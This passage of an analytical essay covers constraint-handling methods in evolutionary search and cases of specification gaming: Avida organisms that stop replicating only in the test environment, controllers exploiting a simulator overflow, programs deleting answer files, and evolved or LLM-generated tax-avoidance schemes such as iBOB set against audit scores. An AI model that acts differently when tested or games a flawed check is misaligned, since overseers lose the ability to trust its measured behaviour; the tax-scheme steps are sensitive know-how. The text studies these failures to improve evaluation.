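A tolerance of zero gives Deb's order, and an infinite tolerance ignores the rule. At ε = 0.3, the order is B, A, C. B can rank first because its violation is within the tolerance, while C ranks last however high its score. A penalty weight can't guarantee this, because a large enough gain in score can offset a violation of any size.

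The tolerance also has the same units as the rule. The delivery firm could compare plans on parcels alone when their total excess is below half an hour, then shrink that allowance to zero over the run. If the allowance never shrank, B would still win at the end. *DE-2LS* (2026), which presents a method for constrained numerical problems, describes this comparison as typical and calls a candidate within the tolerance "quasi-feasible".

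### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao's alternative leaves some comparisons to chance. The designer sets a probability P of ignoring the violations when comparing two candidates, and the procedure then sorts the population much as a bubble sort would:

1. Put the N candidates in random order.
2. Take the first two. If both are feasible, compare their scores.
3. If at least one is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below P, compare the scores as if there were no rule. Otherwise compare the violations.
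4. Swap the two if they stand in the wrong order, and move on to the next neighbouring pair until the end of the list.
5. Repeat the sweep up to N times, stopping early if a sweep produces no swap.

Here is one possible run with P = 0.45, starting from the order C, B, A:

| Sweep | First pair | Second pair | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and B: draw 0.71, compare violations, swap | C and A: draw 0.30, compare scores, no swap | B, C, A |
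| 2 | B and C: draw 0.52, compare violations, no swap | C and A: draw 0.88, compare violations, swap | B, A, C |
| 3 | B and A: draw 0.60, compare violations, swap | B and C: draw 0.20, compare scores, swap | A, C, B |

No penalty weight can produce the final order, because C beats B only at weights below 62.5 and A beats C only at weights above 80. Other random draws could have put B or C first. A violator with a good score therefore has some chance of surviving each generation, even if its violation is large, but its survival isn't guaranteed. The search can still pass through forbidden regions, without one high-scoring violator taking over as it would under a low weight.

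P has to stay below one half. If one candidate has the lower violation and the other has the higher score, the first wins a comparison with probability 1 − P, which is 55% at P = 0.45. This small advantage accumulates over repeated comparisons, so that the first candidate wins the majority of 101 comparisons about 84% of the time. Runarsson and Yao make this argument with the binomial distribution. With enough sweeps, any P below one half leads to the order that a very high weight would give, and any P above it leads to the order by score alone. They therefore fixed the number of sweeps and adjusted only P.

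They tested the method on 13 benchmark functions, with 30 independent runs on each. Every generation produced 200 candidates, and the 30 highest-ranked became the parents of the next. They varied P, the probability that a comparison involving a violator ignores the violation. Values above one half made feasible solutions very hard to find, except on a function whose best solution is feasible even when the constraints are ignored. Their main results, at P = 0.45, were significantly better than the latest published ones on all but one problem. The algorithm handled constraints only through ranking, with no mutation or crossover designed for them. This supports their claim that the balance between score and violation matters more than elaborate operators, at least on mathematical test functions with exactly computable constraints.

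Later work made the method depend on the stage of the search. *Differential evolution with dynamic stochastic selection* lowers the comparison probability linearly during the run, so violators with good scores are most likely to survive early on. Wang et al. (2007), in *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, switch between three schemes, depending on whether none, some or all of the candidates are feasible. On 13 benchmark functions, they found this approach competitive with or superior to stochastic ranking and other leading methods.

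### Violation as a second objective

A designer can also treat a high score and a low violation as two separate objectives and have the search compare candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

A, B and C all survive because each higher score comes with a larger violation. A fourth candidate with a score of 110 and a violation of 0.3 would drop out, since B scores more and violates less. A candidate that violates the rule therefore survives if no rival scores at least as high with the same or less violation. This preserves many different starting points for later candidates, and at the end the designer can see how many points are lost by complying fully, which in this case is 30 compared with B and 80 compared with C.

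The drawback is that this comparison does not favour A, so a search may spend most of its effort on candidates like C that nobody would be allowed to use. Runarsson and Yao doubt that the approach makes the problem easier, because a multi-objective search still has to balance its objectives. The designer must also add a rule for the final choice, such as taking the best candidate with zero violation.

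### Comparisons on realistic and changing problems

Vaz and colleagues compared seven kinds of penalty on eight design problems. Six of the problems are defined by formulas, including the design of a truss, a disc brake and a submarine. The other two use simulation data. One is a Mazda problem about sharing parts between three car models while keeping the cars light, and the other is choosing a landing site on the moon. Every problem has several objectives, so the researchers measured hypervolume, which grows as the set of solutions covers more and better trade-offs. They ran each kind of penalty 21 times per problem, with 30,000 evaluations per run, and rescaled constraint violations to between 0 and 1 at every step.

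| Penalty | Truss | Disc brake | Submarine | Mazda | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Fixed weight of 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Higher weights for worse violations | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Slowly growing | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Fast growing | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
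| Self-adaptive | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Three stages | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On the problems defined by formulas, a fixed weight does about as well as the alternatives. A weight of 1,000 gives the best result for the disc brake and ties for the best on the submarine, where the three-stage schedule is clearly worse. All seven penalties tie on two other problems, a welded beam and a car's resistance to side impact. Changing the weight a thousandfold hardly matters on these problems.

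The choice matters more on the simulated problems. For the Mazda cars, the fast-growing and three-stage penalties reach 0.09, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the fixed weights. The moon-landing results show the same pattern but are less certain, because the standard deviation between runs is about 0.3 for most methods. Fixed weights were ahead in the early generations, but the rising penalties overtook them after growing. The Mazda runs had not converged when the budget ran out, so longer runs might have changed the ranking.

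Ameca-Alducin and colleagues tested constraint handling on problems that change during the search, as a problem would if a legislature amended a law. They ran a simple penalty with a fixed coefficient of 2.5, Deb's rules, the epsilon comparison and stochastic ranking 30 times on each of 14 test functions. No technique was best overall. Deb's rules and the epsilon comparison had the lowest average error, and stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it succeeded. The simple penalty most often came within 0.0001 of the best known solution, but its average error could be large. On one function it was 2.3, compared with about 0.2 for both Deb's rules and the epsilon comparison.

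The best technique varies with the problem, so some researchers use a trained controller to choose one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives its controller seven options, including the death penalty, a weighted penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, an epsilon comparison with a tolerance of 0.05, and stochastic ranking.

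### Language models that write part of the method

A language model can also write the constraint-handling rule. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4CMO*, used DeepSeek-R1 to redesign parts of an evolutionary algorithm, including the formula that shrinks the tolerance ε. Their algorithm keeps two populations. The main one always follows a version of Deb's rules with zero tolerance. The auxiliary one at first ignores the constraints, and later works under a tolerance that starts from

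ε = 0.2 · exp(−20 s)

where s is the fraction of the second stage that has passed. This formula is strict. The tolerance falls to 0.027 after a tenth of the stage and to about 0.001 after a quarter.

The researchers prompted the model for replacement formulas, tested them, described what they had observed and prompted it again. On 14 test problems, the last version beat the starting formula on six and lost on one, with no significant difference on the other seven. On a larger set of 61 functions, restoring the old formula made the finished algorithm significantly worse on 14 and better on two. The gain is real but modest, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure relies on the designers' observations. The division of labour is sensible for governance because the model's formula sets how long the auxiliary population may explore forbidden candidates but does not affect the zero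 tolerance in the main population, which supplies the final answer.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization*, removed the human from the loop. Their model, also DeepSeek-R1, writes the code that produces new candidates. This code receives the candidates, their scores and their constraint values as separate inputs, so it can treat a high-scoring candidate that violates constraints differently from a low-scoring one that satisfies them. The resulting algorithm found feasible solutions for two thirds of the functions in a standard test set, while its competitors did so for between a third and a half. However, their example prompt asks for a mutation rule, so the experiment is evidence about how to generate candidates rather than how to rank those that violate constraints.

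### Showing violators to the model

When the language model writes the candidates themselves, one that violates a constraint can be useful even if it never becomes a parent. *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the search for new materials. A task sets limits on several properties. A wide-bandgap semiconductor, for example, needs a band gap of at least 2.5 electronvolts and a formation energy of at most −1.0 electronvolts per atom. Another task excludes lead, mercury and other toxic elements.

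The model proposes a crystal structure, and the evaluator predicts its properties and computes

S = Σ wᵢ Φᵢ

where Φᵢ measures how well the material meets requirement i and wᵢ is the importance of that requirement. A candidate that meets every requirement goes into a success memory, and any other goes into a failure memory. The next prompt contains examples from both, along with the task's limits and chemical rules for changing a material.

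Listing the failures gives the model information that S alone doesn't. Two materials may have the same low total, one because its band gap is slightly too small and the other because it is unstable. A model given the materials and the limits each one misses can try to widen the gap of the first and stabilise the second. The weights wᵢ still affect which examples reach the prompt, but they are no longer the model's only source of information about the rules.

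Abhyankar and colleagues tested the system on 14 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, 33.6% of its candidates for the semiconductor task met all the limits, compared with 6.6% for the best competing method. For the task without toxic elements, the figures were 19.4% and 1.1%. The system did worse than a competitor on structural materials for aerospace, with 1.0% against 7.3%.

A separate test on four tasks with looser limits added the components one at a time. The share of candidates that met the limits was 4.4% for the model alone, 15.1% with memory and feedback, 29.8% for an evolutionary search with several subpopulations, and 30.2% for the full system. Memory clearly helps, but the test added successes and failures to it at the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the failures.

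### The assumption that the measurement is right

All these methods rely on the measured violation, so a growing penalty misses candidate D, the undetected violator with a score of 150, just as a fixed one does. Deb's rules rank D above A on score and above B and C on violation, and the epsilon comparison also ranks it first at any tolerance below 1. In stochastic ranking, D beats A and B regardless of the random draw. If violation is a second objective, D dominates A and B, leaving only C and D non-dominated.

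An adaptive penalty can even become more lenient because of D. D's violations go undetected, so every copy of D counts as feasible and raises the feasible share r. In Tessema and Yen's scheme, a rise in r from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts C's adjusted cost from 1.90 to 1.20, so undetected violations reduce the penalty for a large detected one.

Under Deb's rules, a falsely reported violation also does harm, because it makes even an excellent lawful candidate lose to every candidate judged feasible. A small tolerance can absorb such errors, but it also admits real breaches of the same size. Runarsson and Yao had to allow small deviations from equality constraints, and they note that some of their results may therefore be better than the true optimum.

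In LLEMA, the evaluator looks up a material's properties in databases and uses machine-learning predictions for materials missing from them. In one test, 25 to 30% of the candidates met the limits with those predictions, compared with fewer than 5% without them. Most of the successes in that test therefore depend on estimates, and Abhyankar and colleagues list the reliance on predictors and the limited experimental validation among the system's weaknesses. If a prediction is wrong in a material's favour, the material enters the success memory, and the next prompt may present it to the model as an example to follow.

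## Digital-evolution experiments in which a safety measure or filter was evaded

Candidate D, the violator that no penalty weight could affect, had real counterparts long before language models wrote candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised them. In two of these accounts, a safeguard failed. Charles Ofria had built a filter to stop simulated organisms from reproducing faster, and Robert Feldt had used penalties to keep the forces on a landing aircraft within safe limits.

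The collection's organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. People rarely tell stories about filters that work as planned, so the collection cannot show how often filters fail. Lehman and colleagues write that the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what experimenters mean to select for and what they actually select for. They base this on practitioners' experience rather than a count, and leave a survey to future work.

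### Ofria's filter against faster replication

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. In Avida, a platform that Ofria helped to develop, the copying is imperfect, so some offspring carry mutations. No fitness function scores the organisms, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. An organism can speed itself up by performing tasks, which are logic functions on numbers it receives from its environment. Avida-ED, a classroom version of the platform, has nine such tasks.

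Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. According to Caltech, a 2001 study from this line of research compared 12 pairs of organisms in which one member replicated 1.5 times as fast as the other. In every pair, the slower one won once the mutation rate was high enough, presumably because mutations did less damage to its descendants. To study this robustness separately from replication speed, Ofria wanted to stop replication rates from rising.

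The experimenter set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent there and left the rest in the population. This was a hard filter, with any measured gain in speed counted as a violation.

Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to climb again. Ofria discovered that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The filter had no lower limit, so organisms with a replication rate of zero in the test passed. In the normal environment, they performed tasks and replicated quickly.

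Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used the randomness to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of showing no gain during its test. If it passes, it and its descendants still get the extra speed about half the time.

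The new test was too weak because an organism that performs the task with probability p passes with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.9, one such mutant in ten passes, but if ten arise independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so a mutant that passed could then produce exact copies without further testing. Testing each mutant five times would cut the pass rate from 50% to 3% at p = 0.5, but only from 90% to 59% at p = 0.1.

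Ofria finally succeeded by measuring replication in the population itself. He tracked the rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could pass this check only by replicating slowly in the population.

The delivery firm could do something similar by recording hours in the vans instead of calculating them from a map. But Ofria could delete an organism without harming anyone, whereas the firm would learn that a plan was unlawful only after a driver had followed it.

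Lehman and colleagues don't report measurements for this episode, such as how many generations passed before the rates rose or how many populations evaded the filter. The episode is still good evidence that such evasion can happen, and that matching the test inputs to normal conditions may not prevent it.

### Feldt's penalties for braking an aircraft

The fitness function in Feldt's search consisted entirely of penalties. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system in which an incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program sets a new braking pressure on the drums for every ten metres of cable that runs out. Feldt's system stops aircraft on a runway, although Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier.

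The program has 335 metres to stop an aircraft that weighs 4 to 25 tonnes and arrives at 30 to 100 metres per second. It must also keep the force in the cable to at most 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration to at most 2.8 g, and the force on the aircraft's hook within a limit that depends on the aircraft's mass and speed.

These requirements are hard to meet together. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives a target stopping distance of 275 metres. An aircraft that arrives at 100 metres per second and stops in that distance decelerates at 1.9 g on average. If the program hardly brakes for the first half of the 335 metres, it must then exceed 2.8 g or let the aircraft overrun.

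A simulator calculated the forces in each test landing, and every broken limit brought a penalty. For an overrun, 80% of the maximum penalty was fixed, and the rest depended on the aircraft's speed at the 335-metre mark. Feldt added this graded part to distinguish programs that almost stopped the aircraft from those that did not brake it. The fitness was the sum of the penalties on all four criteria over all test landings, so a perfect program would score zero.

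Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, near-perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. If the force was too large for the computer to store, the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. This meant no penalty for stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so a program could get a perfect score by braking violently enough to cause the overflow.

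This fault is called an overflow. An old car's odometer overflows when it goes from 99,999 to 00,000. Suppose a simulator stores forces in units of 10 newtons, as whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. A force of 400 kilonewtons is stored as 40,000, which is above the cable limit of 36,000, so the program receives a penalty. A force of 660 kilonewtons should be stored as 66,000, but the count restarts from zero after 65,535, so it is stored as 464, which represents less than 5 kilonewtons. The program with the more dangerous force therefore has a measured violation of zero and, like candidate D, avoids the penalty, however large it is.

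The overflow story comes from the 2018 collection, and Feldt's 1998 paper on diverse software versions does not report it. Feldt warns there that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure" in the development process. The paper's results appear to come from a simulator without the fault. After 200 generations of 1,000 programs each, the best of the 80 evolved controllers still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average one failed about 1,300. In *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) concluded that the task had proved too hard for the algorithm. The early near-perfect scores were therefore far better than any the search could achieve without exploiting the overflow.

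In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) reports that none of 400 evolved controllers exceeded the limit on cable force, and suggests that a weaker, cheaper cable might do. That may well be right, but a faulty force calculation could also produce a count of zero violations, so an engineer should test the calculation before ordering a weaker cable.

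### Why the two faults need different remedies

Ofria's measurement was accurate. The organisms stopped replicating in the test environment but behaved differently in the normal one. Feldt's programs braked equally violently every time the simulator ran them, but the simulator recorded the force wrongly.

Fixing one fault would therefore not have fixed the other. More realistic test landings would still have produced a zero whenever the force overflowed. Measuring replication more precisely in the test environment would only have confirmed that Ofria's organisms had stopped replicating.

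When a measure fails at extreme values, the designer must check the measure itself. The simulator can stop with an error when a number leaves the range it can store, and it can compare results that ought to agree. For example, an aircraft that arrives at 100 metres per second and stops within 335 metres must have decelerated at 1.5 g or more on average, so a recorded force near zero must be wrong. Large penalties for implausibly good readings would be a poor substitute for these checks, because some good readings are correct.

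A candidate can also disrupt the evaluation of other candidates. In one experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs, compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others, although the programs were still broken. Storing the answers where candidates have no write access would prevent this.

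In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited each program's processor use to prevent runaway computations. Some of the resulting programs slept forever, which uses no processor time. The evaluator measured processor time correctly, and nothing suggests that the programs behaved differently under test. The problem was how the rule was worded. A limit on total elapsed time would have caught the sleeping programs.

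### Why selection finds such faults without any intention

No organism in Ofria's experiment needed to know that it was being tested. Lehman and colleagues don't give the order in which the mutations occurred, but one possible route is easy to describe:

1. A mutation makes an organism halt when it receives the test inputs. If those numbers rarely occur in the normal environment, the change does almost no harm there. The filter passes the mutant because it is not faster than its parent.
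2. One of its descendants gains a mutation that speeds up replication. In most organisms the filter would detect the gain and delete the carrier. This descendant halts in the test, so the gain doesn't show.
3. The descendant replicates faster than its neighbours, and its copies take over the population.

Each step requires only random mutation and the advantage of faster replication. The filter contributed to the outcome by removing competitors that replicated detectably faster in the test, leaving only the faster organisms it could not detect.

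The overflow probably took even less searching to find. Feldt's published runs began with populations of 1,000 programs, and a randomly built formula can easily return a huge braking pressure. If the earlier search began similarly, its first generation may already have contained programs that triggered the fault, and selection then only had to multiply them. A controller that respects every limit, by contrast, has to match the pressure to each aircraft's mass and speed. Lehman and colleagues say of the collection generally that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

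Patching a measure doesn't weaken selection, so the search may find another loophole. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall, motionless towers. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher, but they still did not jump. The scores alone looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the problem by watching the creatures.

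But a surprisingly good score can also be genuine. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to take a step too far and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism scored perfectly, and the researchers found that it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. It had obeyed the rule, although a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

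## Tax schemes evolved against an audit score

Charles Ofria had to revise his filter by hand each time the digital organisms got past it. Tax authorities have a similar problem. When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) acted against a tax shelter known as BOSS, promoters switched to a variant, Son of BOSS, which the new audit checks missed. STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion And Law Through Heuristics) is a program that evolves a population of tax schemes and a population of audit policies, scoring each against the other.

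Researchers at MIT and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, built STEALTH. MITRE funded the work from September 2012 to August 2015, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The project grew out of an earlier attempt to imitate how people invent tax schemes, which Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues described in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms*. *Detecting tax evasion*, by Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), gives the fullest account of STEALTH.

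The schemes that STEALTH looks for consist of steps that each appear to comply with the tax code. In *Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis*, Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues (2015) compare them to a trick in a school queue. Under the children's rule, you may let a friend in ahead of you but not behind you. A child lets a friend in ahead and then leaves the queue, and the friend lets the child back in ahead. Both moves are allowed, but the friend ends up behind the child, which the rule was meant to prevent. US tax law has doctrines against such combinations. One of them requires transactions to have economic substance and a business purpose, so a scheme can violate the law even when no single step breaks a written rule.

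### Basis and the iBOB scheme

The tax on selling an asset depends on the asset's basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. Someone who buys 100 shares for $20,100 including commission and sells them for $20,900 after commission has a taxable gain of $800. A higher basis means a smaller gain, so an owner who can raise the basis on paper pays less tax.

A partnership pays no income tax but passes its gains and losses on to its partners. Each partner has a share of the basis of the partnership's assets, called the inside basis. When someone buys a partner's share, the price may differ from the inside basis that comes with it. The partnership can correct this with a "section 754 election", which adjusts the buyer's inside basis to reflect the price.

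The scheme called iBOB (Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis) abuses this correction. In the example that Hemberg and colleagues use, a Mr Jones owns 99% of a partnership called JonesCo. JonesCo owns 99% of NewCo, and NewCo owns a hotel worth $200. The paper puts Jones's share of the hotel's value at $198 and his share of its basis at $119, so an ordinary sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. He avoids it as follows:

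1. FamilyTrust, another partnership that Jones controls, buys JonesCo's share of NewCo. It pays with a promissory note for $198, which it has no intention of honouring.
2. A section 754 election raises the inside basis that goes with this share from $119 to $198.
3. NewCo sells the hotel to a Mr Brown for $200. The gain on Jones's share is now $198 − $198 = 0.

JonesCo should owe tax when it sells its share in step 1. But the model taxes a promissory note only when the buyer makes payments, and FamilyTrust never makes any.

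### The audit score as a penalty

An audit policy in STEALTH is a score sheet that assigns points to events that might appear in a series of transactions. Rosen and colleagues modelled the sheets on IRS notices, which typically describe the features of a scheme that the agency will disallow. For example, Hemberg and colleagues break a 2004 change to the partnership rules into three events: someone sells a partnership share for a taxable asset, the partnership has made no section 754 election, and the seller's basis in the non-cash assets exceeds their market value by more than $250,000. A sheet can also assign points to combinations of events.

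The audit score is

s = Σ aᵢ fᵢ, with Σ aᵢ = 1

where aᵢ is the number of points for event i and fᵢ is how often the event occurs in the scheme. Hemberg and colleagues interpret s as the likelihood of an audit. The points must sum to one because auditors have limited resources, so more attention to one event leaves less for the others.

The evader's fitness is dl(1 − s), where dl is the deductible loss that the scheme produces and s is its audit score. A scheme that produces a loss of 100 and triggers one event worth 0.33 points has a fitness of 100 × 0.67 = 67. A scheme with the same loss that triggers no listed event has a fitness of 100. This is a multiplicative penalty like the one in Lark, with the audit score as the measure of violation. The auditor's fitness is the negative of the evader's, −67 for the first scheme and −100 for the second, so a score sheet does better when it assigns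 points to events that occur in profitable schemes.

The auditor's formula also penalizes false alarms. The paper counts a taxable gain as a negative loss, so an honest sale with a gain of 79 has dl = −79. A sheet that ignores the sale gets 79, while one that gives it an audit score of 0.5 gets only 39.5. Oddly, the 0.5 audit score also raises the seller's fitness, from −79 to −39.5. The convention of counting gains as negative losses also leaves the treatment of iBOB unclear. The scheme removes a gain without creating a loss, so its dl would be zero and no audit score could affect its fitness. The program presumably measures the loss from some other baseline, such as the tax due on an ordinary sale.

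Another weakness is that an audited evader loses only the benefit of the scheme. With a loss of 100 and an audit score of 0.9, the fitness is still 10, which is better than not evading. Evasion is therefore profitable at any audit score below one. If each audit also brought a fine of 40, the expected gain at audit score s would be 100(1 − s) − 40s, which falls to zero when s is about 0.71. The model has no such fine, so it can be used to compare audit priorities but not to estimate how much auditing would deter people.

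### How the two populations evolve

Each scheme is stored as a list of whole numbers, which a grammar turns into transactions. At each point, the grammar sets out the options, and the remainder from dividing the next number by the number of options picks one. In the paper's worked example, there are five possible parties, numbered from zero. The number 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, which selects NewCo as the first party. The next number, 10, leaves 0 and selects Brown. Further numbers select the hotel and $200 in cash, so NewCo sells the hotel to Brown for $200. This technique, called grammatical evolution, lets the program use ordinary mutation and crossover on the numbers while producing transactions that always have the right format.

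A simulator then checks whether each transaction is possible, for instance whether the seller owns the asset. It carries out those that are, adjusts the basis, calculates the tax with hand-written rules and counts the events on the score sheet.

The model includes other ways to avoid immediate tax besides iBOB. The hotel can be exchanged for an annuity, which in the model means a promissory note or similar promise of later payment. Two linked parties can also trade with each other. The link is single if one party directly owns part of the other, as with Jones and JonesCo, and double if there is another partnership between them, as with Jones and NewCo. Hemberg and colleagues expected an auditor to find all of these suspicious.

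In each experiment they ran the search 100 times for 100 generations, with 100 schemes and 100 score sheets. The program tested every scheme against half of the sheets and every sheet against half of the schemes. To choose a parent, it picked two candidates and took the fitter one. The experiments differed in what the sheets could detect:

| Experiment | Events that could receive points | Average points at the start | Outcome |
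|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annuity, single link, double link | 0.33 each | iBOB appeared in 34% of runs and then dominated |
| 2 | The same three and iBOB | 0.25 each | iBOB did not spread |
| 3 | The same four, with the lowest always set to zero | 0.25 each | Fitness on both sides kept rising and falling |

### When no audit point can detect iBOB

In the first experiment's runs that found iBOB, the population first moved toward schemes with suspicious transactions, which the score sheets could detect. The sheets then shifted their points to those transactions and lowered the schemes' fitness. iBOB became dominant only after that.

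The experiment has no control group in which the points stay fixed, so it doesn't establish that the auditors drove the evaders to iBOB. An iBOB scheme has an audit score of zero, so with a loss of 100 it would beat a scheme with a fitness of 67 even at the starting points. The program picks the fitter of two candidates, however small the difference, so iBOB could be selected without the auditors making its rivals worse. The delay may only mean that the search took a while to find the right combination of transactions.

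Once iBOB had taken over, the audit points stopped changing. No division of points among the other three events can raise iBOB's audit score above zero, so every sheet does equally badly against it. iBOB is in the same position as candidate D in the numerical example, even though STEALTH's auditors can change their weights every generation.

The remaining 66% of runs followed one of two other patterns. Most commonly, a suspicious scheme spread early, the score sheets came to detect it, and the schemes' fitness stayed low. In other runs, one detectable scheme replaced another until the end. Hemberg and colleagues expect most runs to reach iBOB eventually if given more generations, but they didn't test this.

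On average, the best sheets gave the most points to sales of the hotel for an annuity. These sales were the most common way to avoid the tax, partly because a double-link scheme also requires one. An official who followed the sheets would therefore focus on annuities and would not learn from them that iBOB existed.

### When every scheme is detectable

In the second experiment, the sheets could detect iBOB, and it never spread. The average points stayed at about 0.25 for each of the four events. The paper describes the fitness of the schemes as minimal throughout.

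A simplified calculation shows why the points would stay equal. Suppose four schemes each produce a loss of 100 and trigger a different event once. With 0.25 points on each event, every scheme keeps 75. If a sheet raises one event to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.2, evaders can switch to one of the others and keep 80. No division does better for the auditor than an equal one. Under these assumptions, "minimal" fitness is still three quarters of a scheme's value, even though the auditor can detect all four schemes.

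By the same arithmetic, under a fixed budget, each new event on the sheet closes a gap but weakens the checks on the others. With ten equally profitable schemes and ten events, the equal share is 0.1 and each scheme keeps 90. Schemes that trigger several events at once are easier to deter because their points add up.

### Limited audit resources

The third experiment made resources even scarcer. After each change to a score sheet, the lowest of its four points became zero, so every sheet ignored one event. Hemberg and colleagues did this to produce lasting oscillations, because they assume that evaders and auditors adapt to each other endlessly.

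Suppose most sheets give 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 to the four events. A scheme that triggers only the fourth event keeps its full value and spreads. The sheets then gradually move points to the fourth event, but this reduces another event to zero, and evaders switch to that one. In the experiment, a new undetected scheme spread very quickly, while the score sheets took longer to respond. A sheet that could detect the scheme sometimes existed for a while before the scheme began to decline, because the sheet first had to spread through its own population.

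The researchers say this delay mirrors real audits. That may be right, but they didn't compare the simulated delay with any audit records, and they included the constraint to cause oscillations.

The result also depends on the auditors behaving alike. Suppose there are four sheets, each ignoring a different event and giving 1/3 to the other three. If an authority picks one at random for each audit, every event averages 0.25 points, as in the second experiment, and evaders have no safe event to switch to. The blind spot is dangerous because selection copies the most successful sheet until most of the population has it. A tax agency with too few auditors could avoid this by varying its priorities unpredictably.

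### What an evolving penalty can add

With co-evolution, the designer doesn't have to choose penalty weights in advance, because the audit points shift to the schemes that currently pay best. It can also provide early warning, since an agency that plans to concentrate on annuities can simulate that focus and see which schemes become attractive instead. STEALTH needs no taxpayer data for this, so it avoids privacy problems and isn't limited to schemes that auditors have already caught.

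However, the auditors in STEALTH can only divide points among the events the programmers listed. They cannot add a new event, so they cannot do what Ofria did when he changed where he measured replication.

 

The fitness values are also hard to interpret, because each side's score depends on its current opponents. A scheme with a fitness of 100 in generation 80 beats the sheets of that generation, but it might have failed against those of generation 20. Hemberg and colleagues warn of a related problem called disengagement. If the sheets become so strict that every scheme fails equally, selection cannot favor any of them and the search stalls.

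The search space was small, too. The published grammar has five parties and ten possible assets, counting each of three cash amounts separately, which allows only 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 transactions. iBOB needs two transactions, so there are about six million ordered pairs, many of them impossible, and a computer could check them all. The researchers also chose the parties, assets and tax rules with iBOB in mind, and they acknowledge that the search needed a limited grammar. The experiments therefore show that STEALTH can rediscover a known scheme in a setting designed around that scheme.

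In a further test, the researchers put two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel and ran 100 searches with populations of 500. FamilyTrust could now buy into the chain at several levels, but only a share in the partnership that directly owned the hotel would remove the tax. The search found this version and never settled on a purchase higher up the chain. The audit points were fixed in this test, so a search can find an iBOB-type scheme without evolving auditors, at least with a larger population.

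### Language models as evaders and auditors

*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), an MIT thesis supervised by two of STEALTH's developers, replaces the fixed grammar and the fixed list of events with language models. One model, the planner, proposes transactions that reduce both tax and suspicion, and another, the auditor, writes patterns for detecting avoidance. The planner consistently found iBOB, along with variants that Bhattacharya describes as more effective than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more targeted, and the two again oscillated.

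An auditor that writes its own patterns can, in principle, close a gap like the one in STEALTH's first experiment. The rediscovery of iBOB is weaker evidence because descriptions of the scheme were public years earlier and may have been in the model's training data.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested two models on a wider range of schemes. They reconstructed 36 known US tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours. They gave the models the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

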